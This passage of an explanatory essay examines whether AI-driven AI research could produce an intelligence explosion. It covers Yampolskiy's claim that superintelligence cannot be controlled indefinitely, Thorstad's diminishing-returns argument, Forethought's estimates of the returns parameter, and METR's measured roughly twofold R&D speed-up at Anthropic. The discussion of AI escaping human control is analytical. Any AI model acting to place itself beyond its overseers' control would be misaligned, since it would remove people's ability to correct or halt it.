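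Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh differs somewhat from the 2017 chapter but doesn't reverse it. In the reply, he accepted that limits exist but thought they might be too remote to matter. He conceded that Walsh had a stronger objection, which was that being good at intellectual tasks is different from being able to improve one's own intelligence. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive" and cites the reply when discussing them.

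Yampolskiy's later view of control is much further from the chapter. In a 2024 UofL News interview, *UofL AI safety expert says artificial superintelligence could harm humanity*, he said he didn't think people could control superintelligence indefinitely. He argued that it would be smarter than people and would learn, act and change faster, and that there is no precedent for less capable agents staying in charge of more capable ones forever. He wanted companies to stop developing general superintelligence until someone could prove that a safety mechanism would work at any level of intelligence.

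If people can't control a system much smarter than they are, they can't do so after a slow takeoff either. In that case, even if the chapter is right about diminishing returns, its claim that people could halt a dangerous situation holds only if the slowdown keeps AI below that level or people stop it before it gets there.

Yampolskiy still saw value in delay, so he encouraged people to burden AI companies with regulation, even pointless regulation. Diminishing returns would also cause delay, but he doubted that anyone would find a way to control superintelligence, however long they had. When asked for the best case, he said he might be "completely wrong".

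## What has been measured in AI research

If AI took over AI research, the research could speed up or slow down, depending on how fast its returns fall. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the historical record points to a slowdown. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, and objects only to the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours.

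In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad regards a claim of such growth as extraordinary and in need of very strong evidence. He compares these projections with a 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth to an infinite population by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at about 11 billion by 2100.

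### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The fish in the shallows are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, the US Food and Drug Administration approved over forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, it approved fewer than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar bought about half as much growth.

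His closest example to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because the industry put far more people and money into the work.

These figures are good evidence that returns diminish, but they don't imply that r, the returns parameter, is below 1. The chip figures suggest a high r. Chip capacity doubled every two years for 43 years, or about 21 times, while effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of capacity, which makes r about 5. No explosion followed, because better chips didn't automatically supply more chip researchers.

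Thorstad anticipates the reply that AI researchers might escape diminishing returns. He grants that AI would be better at handling a large body of knowledge, but says the easy ideas run out because of the nature of the research problem, whoever works on it. He adds that even a slow decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. That is true, but the supply of AI research would compound too.

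He also argues that a single bottleneck can limit the speed of the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time is removed and the rest stays the same, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. This is a strong objection to unlimited acceleration, though making AI research ten times as fast would still be an enormous change.

Thorstad's remaining evidence is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear performance gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The chess and Go results use Elo ratings, so Ord's objection to Felten's chess record applies to them too. The other three are less open to that objection. But all five measure returns to computing power, so they can't directly settle the returns to research effort, since researchers might find a better method for the same computer.

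Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing was only somewhat better at design, yet he could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. It doesn't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. Almost any measurement of this kind has the same limit, so low returns in one field don't show that AI research has already reached the stage of low returns.

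### Estimating the returns parameter

Forethought, a research organisation, tried to estimate r for AI software in its 2025 report. The basic method is to compare how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. If software efficiency doubles every nine months and the number of researchers doubles every twelve, r is 12/9, or about 1.3.

Efficiency here usually means how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given standard. For language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated that this efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. Epoch also estimated r in five areas of software, and Forethought made a much rougher estimate for algorithms in general.

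| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's five estimates. It ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate doesn't show whether r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2.4 times as much effort as the last if r is 0.8, but only 1.3 times as much if r is 2.4.

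Forethought then adjusted these figures upwards. Techniques applied after the main training, such as fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training and might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency might raise it by another factor of two. Forethought settled on a range of about 1 to 4 for r.

But these estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Researchers could run more and larger experiments each year and look for easy improvements at scales nobody had tried. With hardware fixed, those opportunities would shrink, so Forethought cut its range to about 0.5 to 2.

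Values within that range imply very different rates of progress. Suppose the first doubling takes one month, and ignore duplicated work, as Forethought does in its projections. With an r of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and ten doublings take 85 years. With an r of 2, each takes 29% less time than the last, and ten take just over three months. The adjustments that produced the range are also judgements rather than measurements, so the estimate shows only that a software intelligence explosion is plausible.

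Forethought calls an intelligence explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't prevent it. It expects AI researchers to get more from each experiment by catching bugs beforehand, stopping unpromising runs early and extrapolating from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Extrapolation helps only if small experiments are a good guide to large ones, and a new method may behave differently at full scale.

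Training time is the other obstacle. If a training run takes two months and software becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful system. Forethought therefore thinks training time would probably delay an explosion, not prevent it. This argument requires runs to keep getting shorter, but Ord doubts that the time between AI generations can approach zero.

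### Why counting researchers is a poor measure of effort

The number of people in a field is easier to find than the amount of useful research they do. If the newcomers are less able than the people who started the field, headcount overstates the growth in effort, and the true r is higher than the estimate. The figure of 4 for algorithms in general is especially doubtful because it relies on the growth of American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and most programmers and graduates never design a new algorithm.

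Leaving out computing power makes r look too high. In an invented example, software doubles four times while the number of researchers doubles twice, which seems to give an r of 2. Over the same period, the computing power available for experiments doubles eight times. If researchers and computing power matter equally, total effort has doubled five times, and r is 0.8.

If the hardware then stops growing, doubling only the number of researchers produces 0.4 of a doubling in software. Better software could also reduce the computing each experiment needs, and if it did so in proportion, the figure would return to 0.8. The same historical record is therefore consistent with either an explosion in AI progress or a slowdown, depending on how much of the past progress came from experiments.

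Headcounts also become a less useful measure of research effort as AI does more of the research, because total effort can grow quickly while the number of people stays the same. An estimate that ignores the AI's contribution will overstate returns.

### Automation without acceleration

In *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues describe two readings of AI's growing role in research. Some observers see a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration are coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. It is hard to tell which is right, partly because AI can do more of the work without making progress much faster, and progress can become faster without continuing to accelerate. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for both the extent of automation and its effect on progress. They warn that existing data, mostly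 benchmark scores, may not reflect how much automation happens in practice.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on its code output in the second quarter of 2026, and Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, tried to work out what it implied for the speed of research. Others at METR disagreed with his modelling assumptions and conclusion. A comment on the analysis points out that if coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and every project still needs as much other work, even instant coding can only double the number of projects and the amount of code. A larger rise in code must come partly from writing more code per project or changing which projects people do. Another comment points out that people may test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

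Asking researchers how much AI helps them isn't a reliable alternative. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

Even when AI does add research effort, doubling the speed of progress takes 3.2 times as much effort if λ is 0.6, as in the earlier example.

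Some parts of research remain much harder to automate than coding. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper. Their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This early result covers only one human invention, so it can't establish a general rate, but it suggests that AI could take over much routine research while people still supplied many of the new ideas.

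In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* similarly found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work, with humans still involved.

The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different answer. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, which here meant AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop ran on its own.

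The two accounts are in tension but could both be true. AI could contribute a lot to new models even if the research process as a whole had not become significantly faster by October. Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can release several versions of one generation close together. The October assessment is better evidence of overall speed, though it came before most of those releases.

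### A measured speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of faster progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment.

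METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

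Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8. But METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

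Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check how well the redacted evidence supports them. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's own public estimate in August had been slightly lower, describing the speed-up from AI as substantial but still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed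 that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Whether progress keeps accelerating

METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average pace in two periods. It is good evidence that progress became faster, but a single ratio can't show whether the pace jumped to a new steady rate or was still rising at the end.

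Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that this distinction depends partly on which models are in the data. A single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no other change in the rate, could explain the data from public models alone. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's internal models rule out that explanation, because adding the newest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The increase makes a single jump less likely, but a small change between two uncertain estimates is weak evidence for an explosion.

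METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz reports that it observed no strong diminishing returns. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, and a year is short compared with the many rounds of improvement Thorstad has in mind. A software intelligence explosion is also defined as happening on fixed hardware, and Anthropic's hardware wasn't fixed, so the result doesn't give us a value for r even if AI caused most of the speed-up.

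In the economic model behind r, doubling the percentage rate at which software improves requires doubling the growth rate of research effort. If effort previously had to double every two years, it would now have to double every year. The effect of a one-off boost from AI would therefore fade as improvements became harder to find, while a steady twofold speed-up would mean that AI's contribution was still growing. If future measurements showed the speed-up rising from twofold to threefold and then fourfold without a matching surge in hardware, that would be much stronger evidence that the feedback was overcoming diminishing returns.

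Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If the tests stop distinguishing between the best models, slower growth in scores could reflect the limits of the tests rather than diminishing returns to research.
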